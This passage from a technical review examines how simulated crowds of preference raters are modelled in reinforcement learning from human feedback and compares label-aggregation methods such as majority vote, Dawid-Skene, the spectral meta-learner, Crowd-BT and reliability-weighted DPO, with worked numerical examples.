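The first version of Chhan and colleagues' paper, from January 2024, used quite different ranges but gave the same target error rates of 15% to 40%. Gamma ran from 0.96 to 1, epsilon from 0.1 to 0.5, and beta from −0.5 to −1. With a negative beta, a rater prefers the worse clip more often than not. Flips with an epsilon of up to 0.5 can only bring its error rate down towards 50%, so no such rater could reach the target range. The minus sign is presumably a slip or a convention in the code.

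If the first version's betas were in fact positive, then with a uniform draw, flips alone would give its raters an average error rate of 30%, and those errors would fall on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. In the revised version, flips average 10%, and most of the remaining errors occur on close pairs.

### The same crowd on different pairs

A rater keeps the same beta, gamma and epsilon throughout training, but the reward gaps between clips widen as a robot learns to walk. The gaps shrink again once it walks reliably and nearly every clip earns close to the maximum.

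The next table follows four raters through such changes. All their settings lie within the ranges of the revised version, and gamma is 1.

| Rater | Error at gap 0.1 | Error at gap 1 | Error at gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta = 10, epsilon = 0.05 | 29.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| beta = 10, epsilon = 0.15 | 33.8% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| beta = 0.5, epsilon = 0.02 | 48.8% | 38.2% | 2.6% |
| beta = 0.1, epsilon = 0.2 | 49.9% | 48.5% | 36.1% |
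| Spread | 9 points | 17 points | 13 points |

The third rater is nearly useless on pairs with the smallest gaps but the best of the four on pairs with the largest. It rarely slips but can't detect small differences, while the second rater detects them but slips often. The second rater is better than the third only when the gap is below about 3.7, so a ranking of these raters holds only for a particular set of pairs.

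Chhan and colleagues measured error rates on pairs produced by an agent trained on oracle labels. An agent trained on the crowd's labels will learn at a different pace and produce different pairs, on which the same crowd may be more or less accurate.

Small samples add further variation to the observed error rates. The learner collects 100 pairs per session on the walking task, so a rater with a long-run error rate of 20% will typically be 4 percentage points above or below that in one session. Even raters with identical settings would appear to differ by about that much.

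### Other ways to build a crowd

Other constructions differ mainly in what the program draws for each rater and in whether the chance of an error depends on the gap.

| Construction | What distinguishes the raters | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-PrefRL | beta, gamma and epsilon | epsilon + (1 − 2 × epsilon) / (1 + exp(beta × gap)), if gamma is 1 |
| One accuracy per rater | accuracy a, from a Beta distribution | 1 − a |
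| Dawid and Skene | two error rates, e1 and e2 | e1 if the first option is better, e2 if the second is |
| Experts and random clickers | type | e for experts, 0.5 for clickers |
| One beta per rater | beta | 1 / (1 + exp(beta × gap)) |
| Reliability by topic | a beta for each topic | 1 / (1 + exp(beta for the topic × gap)) |
| Hostile raters | accuracy a below 0.5 | 1 − a, which is above 0.5 |
| Minority with another reward | the reward | without noise, 1 if the two rewards order the pair differently, otherwise 0 |

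Some simulated crowds have no differences between raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own mean and width, and draws all five votes on a pair from one shared probability. Votes split more often on answers with wide curves, so disagreement comes from the answers and weighting the raters would not help.

#### One accuracy per rater

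The simplest way to get a particular average error and spread is to draw each rater's accuracy from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The average accuracy is a / (a + b), and larger values of both parameters make the raters more alike. Beta(55.5, 18.5) gives an average error of 25% with a spread of 5 points, and Beta(13.3, 4.4) gives the same average with a spread of 10 points. In Crowd-PrefRL, by contrast, any change to the ranges alters both the average and the spread.

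*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion understanding, uses a Beta(10, 2) distribution as a prior when estimating the reliability of its human annotators. The prior is a starting assumption that keeps an annotator with few labels from receiving an extreme estimate. The benchmark fits a separate reliability for each annotator on each emotional dimension, and these are model estimates rather than measured accuracies. A simulated crowd drawn from the same distribution would have an average accuracy of 83% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and only about 6 raters in 1,000 would do worse than chance.

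A crowd of this kind consists of B-Pref's Mistake raters, each with its own epsilon.

#### Separate error rates for each answer

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described each observer by a table of probabilities, now usually called a confusion matrix. Each row gives the probability of each label the observer might record for one true answer. For pairwise comparisons, the matrix can represent habits that a single accuracy rate can't, such as favouring whichever option appears first.

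Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time when the first option is better and 65% of the time when the second is. If the better option comes first in half the pairs, the rater errs on 20% of them. If it comes first in 70% of pairs, the rater errs on 14%, although the two accuracies haven't changed. Randomising the order avoids this, but a crowd that favours the first option will still make its mistakes on the same pairs.

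*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits a confusion matrix to each annotator's preference labels, with ties as a third possible answer. It scores each annotator by the average of the matrix's diagonal, which gives the probability of a correct label for each kind of pair. This average can mislead, because an annotator who never calls a tie but is right on 90% of all other pairs scores 60%, below one who is right on 70% of each kind.

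The paper's matrices contain no term for how difficult a comparison is, so an annotator who received mostly close pairs would look less reliable than one who received mostly easy pairs, even if both had the same beta. The paper nevertheless claims that its scores account for difficulty, because it estimates the matrices together with the true answers.

#### Experts and random clickers

Some crowds have two types of rater. In the extreme case, which crowdsourcing researchers call the spammer-hammer model, some workers are always right and the others guess. If a share h of the raters are experts with error rate e and the rest choose at random, the average error rate is h × e + (1 − h) × 0.5, and the standard deviation across raters is (0.5 − e) × √(h × (1 − h)). If three quarters of the raters are experts who err on 10% of pairs, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 17 percentage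 points.

No rater in that crowd has an error rate near 20%. Drawing accuracies from a Beta distribution can produce the same average and spread with many raters in between, so the average and spread don't fully describe a crowd. The difference matters for aggregation because a method can ignore the clickers in the first crowd but has to weigh many middling raters in the second.

The main crowds in the revised Crowd-PrefRL contain no raters who choose purely at random. Every beta is at least 0.1 and every epsilon at most 0.2, so apart from the effects of short-sightedness, each rater is right more than half the time on every pair with a gap in true reward. Chhan and colleagues did include three random raters in one 15-rater crowd of the first version, along with nine who followed the true reward noisily and three who followed it with its sign reversed.

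#### A beta for each rater

A simpler version of Crowd-PrefRL's draw gives each rater a beta and leaves out flips and short-sightedness. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 teachers with betas evenly spaced from 0 to 4 and let the learner choose whom to ask over 100 rounds. Always asking the most rational teacher was clearly worse than choosing the one whose answer should most reduce the expected error. The learner first consulted high-beta teachers to find out which option was better, and later consulted lower-beta teachers to find out by how much.

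The reason is that a rater's mistakes reveal the size of the gap. The precision with which one label measures the gap depends on its Fisher information, beta² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct label. For a given gap, this is highest when beta × gap is about 2.4. If the gap is 3, the best rater has a beta of 0.8, and its label carries about 500 times as much information about the size of the gap as a label from a rater with a beta of 4, who almost never errs on that pair. A crowd with a range of betas is therefore more useful to this learner than a crowd of near-perfect raters. The advantage depends on knowing or estimating each rater's beta, and on the raters choosing by the logistic model.

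Liu and colleagues place this work in a line of research on choosing annotators, which also includes *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026) by Freedman and others. They describe this as an experimental design problem in which the learner selects a comparison and an annotator together. Many of these methods assume that each annotator is equally reliable on every subject.

#### Reliability that varies by topic

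People can be good judges of one subject and poor judges of another, and in PluriHarms, consistency depended more on the theme than on the rater. In separate work from 2026, Liu and colleagues let beta depend on the type of question as well as the rater. They also describe a way to predict beta from an annotator's background.

Suppose one group of raters has a beta of 3 on programming questions and 0.3 on poetry, a second group has the reverse, and every gap is 1. Each rater errs on 5% of pairs in their strong subject and 43% in their weak one. If the two subjects are equally common, every rater has an overall error rate of 24%, so the crowd's spread is zero. Within each subject, though, the spread is 19 points when the groups are equally large. A method that gives each rater a single weight would treat the two groups alike, although the best weights favor the first group on programming and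 the second on poetry.

#### Hostile raters

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, measured against a policy trained in advance to stand in for an expert. A trainer who is wrong more than half the time still provides information if the learning algorithm takes that into account. The trainers judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing two clips. If a trainer's accuracy is C, the number of "right" verdicts on a good action follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability C. For a bad action, the probability of a "right" verdict is 1 − C.

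Under this model, one verdict of "right" multiplies the weight of an action by C / (1 − C), which is 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43 for the four trainers. Praise from the hostile trainer therefore lowers an action's weight, and by a larger factor than praise from the 60% trainer raises it.

Knowing C is essential, so Erskine and colleagues estimate each trainer's accuracy during training. In a small Pac-Man game, an agent that always assumed 80% accuracy did poorly when the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%, while an agent that estimated it did well at every level. The agent that assumed 80% got the best result when 80% was correct, so estimating accuracy works less well than using the true value when the experimenter already knows it. Each trainer's accuracy was the same for every action, which makes hostile trainers easier to detect than ones who mislead only on selected questions.

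#### A minority with a different reward

A minority of raters may label carefully but follow a different reward from the majority's. Measured against the majority's reward, they can have the same error rate as raters who click at random, but they make the same "errors" as one another and repeat them when asked again.

In *ABC-Align*, the parameter mu controls how far the teacher's reward is from the true one. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher's weights equal the true ones plus mu times a random direction. With features drawn as in that experiment, the probability that two such rewards rank a pair differently is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. The true weight vector typically has a length of about 4.5, so mu = 1 rotates it by about 13 degrees, and the teacher contradicts the noiseless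 true reward on 7% of pairs. The share rises to about 25% at mu = 4.5 and approaches 50% as mu grows further, because the teacher's reward becomes nearly unrelated to the true one.

Chhan and colleagues simulate raters who judge a simulated one-legged robot by one of two rewards, one for running forward and one for jumping high. In a crowd of 15, 11 raters judge by speed and four by height. In a crowd of 150, 110 judge by speed and 40 by height. The raters label pairs of whole trajectories from an agent that was rewarded for the average of the two rewards.

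After 25,000 training steps, the fastest trajectories tended to jump slightly lower, and the two groups disagreed often enough for the spectral meta-learner's weights to separate them. After 100,000 steps, trajectories that did well on one reward also did well on the other. The groups then gave nearly the same labels, so the minority could no longer be detected in them, although its four members still preferred higher jumps. As with careless raters, the measured composition of the crowd depended on which pairs the raters compared.

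## How the labels of a crowd are combined

When 15 simulated raters label the same pair, their labels often conflict. Most learners accept only one label per pair, so the experimenter needs a rule for merging the labels. Each common rule suits a particular kind of crowd.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

A majority vote picks the option with more labels. If the raters err independently and share an error rate below 50% on each pair, no other rule finds the better option more often. The shared rate can differ from pair to pair, so a majority vote suits both logistic raters with the same beta and Mistake raters with the same error rate.

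Voting also removes information about the size of the reward gap. A logistic rater with beta = 1 errs on 27% of pairs with a reward gap of 1 and on 4.7% of pairs with a gap of 3. The majority of 15 such raters errs on 2.7% of pairs with the smaller gap and on about one in eight million with the larger gap. The merged labels are close to an oracle's, so they show the order of the options but little about how far apart they are.

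A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single rater when raters have different error rates. If one rater has an error rate of 15%, four others have 40%, and all err independently, their majority is wrong on 23.1% of pairs. The experimenter would do better to ask only the first rater.

If raters' errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. A vote from a rater with error rate e multiplies the odds of the chosen option by (1 − e) / e. Suppose one rater has an error rate of 0.15 and four others each have an error rate of 0.4. The first rater's vote multiplies the odds by 5.67, and each of the others' votes multiplies them by 1.5. If all four others disagree with the first rater, their votes together multiply the odds of the other option by 1.5 to the fourth power, or 5.06, so the first rater's choice is still slightly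 more likely to be right.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. The first rater has a weight of 1.73, and the other four have 0.41 each, or 1.62 in total. With these weights, which are the best ones, the vote always matches the first rater's label and is wrong on 15% of pairs. If the other four had error rates of 39%, they could overrule the first rater when unanimous, but the vote's error rate would only fall to 14.9%.

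Five raters who each have an error rate of 35% have the same average error rate as this crowd. Their majority vote is wrong on 23.5% of pairs, and no weighting of the votes does better because all five raters are equally accurate.

To use these weights, an experimenter needs to know each rater's accuracy. One option is to test raters on pairs with known answers, but small tests are unreliable. On 20 test pairs, the measured error rate of a rater whose true rate is 40% will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. A rater who gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every rater's record prevents this and gives that rater a weight of 3.0.

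For purely logistic raters, the odds of a correct label are exp(beta × gap), so the ideal weight is the log of those odds, beta × gap. The gap is the same for everyone who labels a pair, so weighting each rater by beta is right for every pair, even though error rates change with the gap. With accidental flips, the ideal ratio between raters' weights depends on the gap, so no fixed weights are right for both close and wide pairs. For example, a rater with beta = 0.5 and epsilon = 0.02 should get a weight of 0.48 at a gap of 1 and 3.6 at a gap of 10, while a rater with beta = 10 and epsilon = 0.15 should get 1.73 at both.

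### Dawid–Skene estimation

Dawid and Skene, who described each observer by a confusion matrix, also showed how to estimate the matrices without knowing any true answers. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

1. From the current estimates of the raters' error rates, it computes the probability of each possible true answer for every pair.
2. From those probabilities, it re-estimates each rater's error rates. A pair whose first option is better with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a pair in one row of the matrix and 0.2 in the other.

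The first round usually uses the majority vote to estimate the true answers. In the crowd with one good rater and four poor ones, the good rater agrees with the majority on 78% of pairs and each poor one on 70%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 60%. The poor raters look better than they are because their votes help form the majority. After this round, the good rater's vote counts 1.45 times as much as a poor rater's, which is not enough to change any majority decision. With unlimited pairs, the estimates reach the true values after dozens more rounds.

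EM never lowers the likelihood of the observed labels from one round to the next, but it doesn't always reach the highest possible likelihood. With limited data, it can settle on wrong estimates that no small change improves, so the starting guess matters.

Because the confusion matrix has a separate error rate for each true answer, a rater's two possible votes can have different weights. The rater in the earlier example is right 95% of the time when the first option is better and 65% of the time when the second is. A vote for the first option multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.95 / 0.35, or 2.7. A vote for the second multiplies its odds by 0.65 / 0.05, or 13, because this rater seldom chooses the second option when the first is better.

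The model assumes that a rater's chance of error depends only on which answer is true, not on the reward gap, and that raters' errors are independent given the true answer.

### The spectral meta-learner

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) derives the spectral meta-learner (SML), which estimates each rater's accuracy from how often raters agree with one another. It makes the same independence assumption as Dawid–Skene.

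Write each label as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and suppose that each option is better on half the pairs. A rater with accuracy a then has an average label of 2a − 1 when the first option is better and −(2a − 1) when the second is. Since two raters' errors are independent given the true answer, the covariance of their labels is the product

(2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

In the unequal crowd, 2a − 1 is 0.7 for the good rater and 0.2 for each poor one. The good rater's covariance with any poor rater is 0.14, and the covariance between two poor raters is 0.04. The good rater agrees with each poor one on 57% of pairs, and two poor raters agree on 52%. The good rater's accuracy can be calculated from the covariances alone. Multiplying the good rater's covariances with two poor raters, then dividing by the covariance between those two, gives 0.14 × 0.14 / 0.04 = 0.49. The square root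 is 0.7, so the good rater's accuracy is 85%.

The leading eigenvector does this for all raters at once. The covariances form a square table with one row and one column per rater, and every entry off the diagonal is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. A table in which every entry has this form has only one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and that eigenvector's entries are proportional to those numbers, here 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Reversing all the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the method must also assume that most raters do better than chance.

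The diagonal of the covariance matrix needs separate treatment because a label's covariance with itself is its variance, which is 1 here whatever the rater's accuracy. Parisi and colleagues estimate suitable diagonal entries from the others before they compute the eigenvector. Chhan and colleagues define their weights by the leading eigenvector of the empirical covariance matrix. An experimenter who follows this definition literally and leaves the ones on the diagonal would give the good rater only 1.62 times the weight of a poor one. With five raters, this produces the same labels as a majority vote and an error rate of 23.1%. The distortion shrinks as the crowd grows.

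With the correct eigenvector, SML adds up the votes with weights of 0.7 for the good rater and 0.2 for each poor one. The four poor raters overrule the good one if they all agree, since 0.8 exceeds 0.7, and the error rate is 15.2%, compared with 15% under the ideal weights. The ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds that a rater is correct. SML's weight, 2a − 1 for a rater of accuracy a, is close to half of that only when the rater is close to chance. At an accuracy of 60%, the ideal weight is 0.405 and twice the SML weight is 0.4. At 99%, the ideal weight is 4.6 and twice the SML weight is 1.96, so SML gives too little weight to near-perfect raters. Parisi and colleagues recommend using the SML labels instead of the majority vote as the starting guess for EM, which can then correct the weights.

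The covariances are also estimated from a finite number of pairs, with a standard error of about 1 divided by the square root of that number. For 100 pairs the standard error is 0.1, as large as the difference between the good rater's covariances and the poor raters' in this example. For 1,000 pairs it is 0.03. If nearly all the true answers are the same, the covariances shrink towards zero and the accuracies become hard to estimate, but randomising the order of the two options prevents this.

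### Estimating scores and reliability together

Dawid–Skene and SML treat every pair as a separate question, so they need several raters to label the same pairs. The next two methods give each option a score, as a reward model does. A label on one pair then provides evidence about other pairs, and the method can estimate how reliable raters are even if they have no pairs in common.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability eta for each rater to the logistic model. If p is the logistic probability that option A is better than option B, a rater chooses A with probability

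eta × p + (1 − eta) × (1 − p)

This formula describes a logistic choice that is then accidentally flipped with probability epsilon = 1 − eta. A rater with eta = 0.5 chooses at random regardless of the scores, so that rater's labels have no influence on the fit. A rater with eta = 0 reverses every choice, and the method counts each label as a preference for the other option.

To fit the model, Chen and colleagues first set eta to 1 for every rater and estimate the scores, then alternate between updating the reliabilities and the scores. The starting point matters because reversing all the scores and replacing every eta by 1 − eta leaves the likelihood unchanged, so one can't tell from the data alone whether the crowd is mostly honest or mostly hostile. An option that wins every comparison would receive an infinite score, so they add an imaginary option that each real one beats once and loses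 to once. Crowd-BT can also choose which rater should label which pair. On real data, this reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labelling cost.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extends Thurstone's model, in which raters compare noisy impressions of two options. The paper's model divides the noise by an accuracy factor specific to each rater. With Gumbel noise, this factor acts as the rater's own beta, and Gaussian noise gives a probit version of the model. A negative factor represents a hostile rater.

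Jin and colleagues fit the model by alternating between small steps that improve the scores and small steps that improve the accuracy factors. Estimating either set is easy when the other is fixed, but their guarantee requires a starting point near the true values. The method did better than existing ones in their tests on real data, which included judgements of how difficult English texts are.

Crowd-BT and the heterogeneous Thurstone model differ most in how they treat mistakes on obvious pairs. A Crowd-BT rater with eta = 0.9 and a logistic rater with beta = 0.78 both pick the better option 68.5% of the time when the scores differ by 1. When the scores differ by 5, the Crowd-BT rater is right 89.5% of the time and the logistic rater 98%. An error on such a pair is ordinary carelessness under Crowd-BT, but under the heterogeneous Thurstone model it is strong evidence that the rater is poor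 or the scores are wrong.

The table sets each method beside the simulated crowd whose errors it describes.

| Method | What a rater's error rate may depend on | Matching simulated crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The pair, but not the rater | Identical raters |
| Log-odds weights with one accuracy per rater, SML | The rater | Each rater has an epsilon, beta is infinite |
| Dawid–Skene | The rater and which option is better | The same, or raters who favour one position |
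| Crowd-BT | The reward gap and the rater's flip rate | One beta for all, each rater has an epsilon |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone, logistic version | The reward gap and the rater's beta | Each rater has a beta, no flips |

In the main crowds of Chhan and colleagues, both beta and epsilon vary, so none of these models fits them exactly.

### Pooling labels without rater identities

Language-model developers often skip aggregation and fit a single reward model to all the labels pooled together, with no record of who gave which label. The fit depends only on the share of labels each option wins, as if one logistic rater had given them all.

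The average of several logistic raters with different values of beta is not logistic. Suppose half the labels come from a rater with beta = 0.1 and half from one with beta = 10. At a gap of 1, the first picks the better option 52.5% of the time and the second nearly 100%, which averages to 76%. At a gap of 3, the average is 79%. A logistic curve that passes through 76% at the first gap predicts 97% at the second. Using that curve to infer the second gap from the 79% gives a value only 12% larger than the first gap, although the true gap is three times as large.

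Pooling also hides how much the raters differ. A crowd in which everyone is right 76% of the time would produce the same data as the two raters above. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without rater information, no M-estimator (a method that minimises an average loss over the data) can reliably estimate how much the reward gap varies between people.

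Knowing which pairs of labels come from the same person is enough to remove that obstacle. Suppose each person labels two pairs with a gap of 1. If everyone is right 76% of the time, both labels are correct for 58% of people. If half the people have beta = 0.1 and half have beta = 10, average accuracy is still 76%, but both labels are correct for 64% of people. The paper therefore trains a model on these linked labels, without needing to know who the people are.

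#### The learned reward as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from pooled labels. They call anything that influences the labels but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*, such as the rater's identity, the rater's mood or the instructions the rater followed.

A logistic reward model provably ranks options by their Borda count if it is trained on unlimited labels for pairs drawn uniformly at random and is flexible enough to give each option any score. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule in which candidates earn points based on their place in each voter's ranking.

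If all raters share a true reward and differ only in beta, which sets how reliably they choose the better option, the Borda count preserves the correct order. When A is better than B, each rater is more likely to pick A over any third option than to pick B over it, so A wins a larger average share of its comparisons. Pooling the raters' labels therefore distorts the estimated reward gaps between options but not their ranking. This guarantee requires pairs to be sampled uniformly, so a learner with labels for only some of the pairs among four options could rank the wrong one best.

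When raters have different rewards, the ranking can change too. Suppose six raters rank three options A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, for an average of 70%, so the pooled reward model rates B highest. If C weren't among the options, A would win. The six could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives real raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

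The Borda count also ignores how strongly people care. In an example from the paper, an AI assistant advises mostly high-income students on college admissions. These students would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the few who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The learned reward follows the majority even if the average benefit of mentioning the grant is positive.

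Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order agrees with average utility if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every option. The two can differ when some options vary more than others. In one of their simulations, options have values between 0 and 1, and those above 0.8 are worth either twice their nominal value or nothing, with equal probability. An option worth 0.9 on average then has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as an option that is always worth 0.4. The trained reward model's scores closely followed the Borda count. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

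One remedy for combining labels from raters who apply different criteria is to have the reward model predict a range of possible values for each answer. One test used a data set in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary reward model trained on all the labels preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. Scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This works because a reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so its low end gives it a low score.

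### Voting rules as estimators

The ten raters above might instead share one true ranking but make mistakes in their labels. The best estimate of that ranking then depends on the kind of mistakes they make.

Suppose first that each rater has the same chance of reversing any pair of options, and that reversals are independent except that each rater's judgements must form a consistent ranking. The most likely true ranking is then the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 22 of the 30 judgements and no other ranking agrees with more than 20, so A is probably best.

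Suppose instead that a rater's ranking becomes twice as likely for each place higher it puts the truly best option. Six raters put A first, two places above the bottom, and the others put it last, so A's places above the bottom total 12. B's total is 14, because those six raters put it second and the others put it first. B's two extra places make the data four times as likely if B is best as if A is.

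In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that every voting rule that awards points by position, including the Borda count, finds the most likely winner under some model of independent errors. Some other rules have no such model, including Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Ioannis Caragiannis, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah (2013) considered this standard too strict. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, they asked how many votes a rule needs to recover the true ranking, and which rules always recover it as the number of votes grows. They found a family of rules that do so under many error models. These rules follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Under the model of equally likely reversals, the number of votes they need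 grows logarithmically with the number of options, while plurality voting, which counts only first places, needs far more.

A rule of this family would choose A in the example. An experimenter who doesn't know how raters err may be better off with its wider guarantee than with a rule that is optimal under one model. But the guarantee assumes that the raters share a true ranking, and if the ten raters want different things, there is no such ranking to recover.

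### Estimating reliability while training a language model

Since 2025, several papers have applied these older models to language models, whose training data often contain only a few labels per pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that a rater labels carefully with probability eta and otherwise at random. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with a reliability of (1 + eta) / 2, except that it assumes no rater is wrong more often than right. The paper estimates eta so that companies can assess their raters, and it also considers raters who choose how attentive to be based on how the company organises the work.

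*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Crowd-BT's scores with a language model. During training, the method computes the probability that each label is correct from the rater's estimated reliability and the language model's own probability for that preference. For example, if the model gives a label a 20% chance of matching the true preference, the label is correct with probability 69% when the rater's reliability is 0.9 and 27% when it is 0.6. The training loss weights the label by this probability and the opposite preference by the remainder. The method then updates the rater's reliability as a running average of the probabilities for that rater's labels.

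A second method, from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, runs Dawid–Skene on the labels and discards the pairs it classifies as ties. It then trains with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild. If the paper's scaling constant is 1, a pair that splits five equally reliable raters three to two still counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

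Both papers tested their methods on MultiPref, a data set with labels from 227 identified people, and the second also used HelpSteer2. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The rates are corrected for that model's preference for long answers.

| Method, data set and base model | Plain DPO | DPO with estimated reliability |
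|---|---|---|
| RE-PO, MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO, MultiPref, Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Dawid–Skene, MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Dawid–Skene, MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Dawid–Skene, HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Dawid–Skene, HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 46.4% |

The gains are consistent but do not establish that the methods identify good raters. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so the second method treats each position in the list of labels as one person. The paper found that the six positions had different scoring habits, but it lists as a limitation that different people may have filled the same position.

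On MultiPref, the Dawid–Skene step raised the share of ties from 12% with plain voting to 29%, so the learner trained on fewer and less disputed pairs. Part of the gain may come from dropping disputed pairs, which doesn't require knowing which raters are reliable. The paper tested a related explanation by discarding the pairs on which raters said they were least confident. This raised the Llama win rate from 35.6% to 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for the full method. Without the extra weight on agreed pairs, the win rate was still 37.5%, so the weighting mattered less than the new labels.

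Cao, Xu and colleagues report their largest gain, from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B, on data without rater identities. They treated all the labels as one rater's, so RE-PO could only discount labels that were implausible under the language model itself. The result also depended on the initial reliability setting. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave between 30.9% and 31.4% on the same benchmark. Simple label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons by this measure.

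RE-PO was also tested on simulated raters with known reliabilities. The test took GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, added different amounts of noise to copies of a data set, and treated each copy as a separate rater. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. If every pair was equally likely to get an added error, these raters matched the flip model that RE-PO assumes, so the test shows that the estimation works when that model is correct.

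Another weakness of RE-PO is that it estimates the raters' reliability partly from the language model being trained. Cao, Xu and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. Raters who disagree with the model for good reasons would then lose influence, along with careless raters.

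## How the assumed errors change the comparison of aggregation methods

Every aggregation method assumes something about how raters err, so the errors an experimenter programs into a simulated crowd can determine which method performs best. The comparison by Chhan and colleagues is a useful starting point because it also evaluates the agents trained on the labels.

### SML against the majority vote in Crowd-PrefRL

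Chhan and colleagues compared SML with the majority vote on their 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, using pairs of clips from Walker-walk, in which a two-legged robot learns to walk. SML's labels had the lower error rate in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by 0 to 4 percentage points. The gain grew with the spread of error rates and was about the same for all three crowd sizes. In nearly all crowds, SML's labels were also more accurate than the best single rater's.

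A gain of 4 points is surprisingly large for a crowd of 15. If raters with an average error rate of 25% erred independently, and each had the same error rate on every pair, their majority would be wrong on at most 1.7% of pairs, so no method could beat it by more than 1.7 points. The majority would be wrong on 4% of pairs only if the raters' average error rate were about 29%. Unless raters in the larger crowds erred that often, the majority vote must have failed mainly on close pairs, where most logistic raters are nearly guessing.

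Agents then trained for 4 million steps each on Walker-walk, Quadruped-walk (a four-legged robot) and Cheetah-run (a running robot), using labels from the two 15-rater crowds chosen for training. With the crowd on which SML led by about 4 points, agents trained on its labels got higher returns than those trained on the majority's labels on all three tasks, and came close to oracle-trained agents on the two walking tasks. SML's advantage was smaller with the other crowd, on which the two methods had been about level. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains in label accuracy compound because a better reward model early in training produces a better agent later, but they did not test this explanation separately.

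They ran each configuration ten times, dropped the two best and two worst runs by final return, and reported the mean and standard error of the other six. This limits the influence of outliers but removes much of the variation that a standard error should measure. If returns followed a bell curve, the reported error bars would be about a third too narrow. According to the abstract, agents trained on SML's labels usually did better than agents trained on any individual's preferences, but the experiments compare only SML's labels with the best rater's, and no agent was trained on one rater alone.

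#### Finding a minority

In the crowd of 15, four raters wanted a one-legged robot to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, with labels on 100 pairs of trajectories, SML gave this minority negative weights and the majority positive ones. After 100,000 steps, its weights no longer separated the two groups.

A negative weight means that a rater disagrees with most of the crowd on more than half the pairs, which makes the rater unusually easy to tell from a careless one. If the two groups had disagreed on 30% of pairs and made no errors, each minority rater would have had a positive weight, about 0.56 times that of a majority rater. A careless rater who erred independently on 30% of pairs would have had about 0.4 times the weight of a majority rater. It would be hard to tell these two kinds of rater apart by their weights alone, but possible from their labels, because minority raters agree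 with one another and careless raters mostly don't.

For a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40, Chhan and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the weights and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups. This gave two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When they ran SML separately within each inferred group at 25,000 steps, the labels were wrong on about 1% of pairs for the minority and on none for the majority, measured against each group's own reward.

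#### Limits of the experiments

Chhan and colleagues list two main limitations: every rater must label every pair, and no human raters took part. The experiments do not show whether the learner would do better if the 15 labels that a crowd gives one pair were spread over 15 different pairs.

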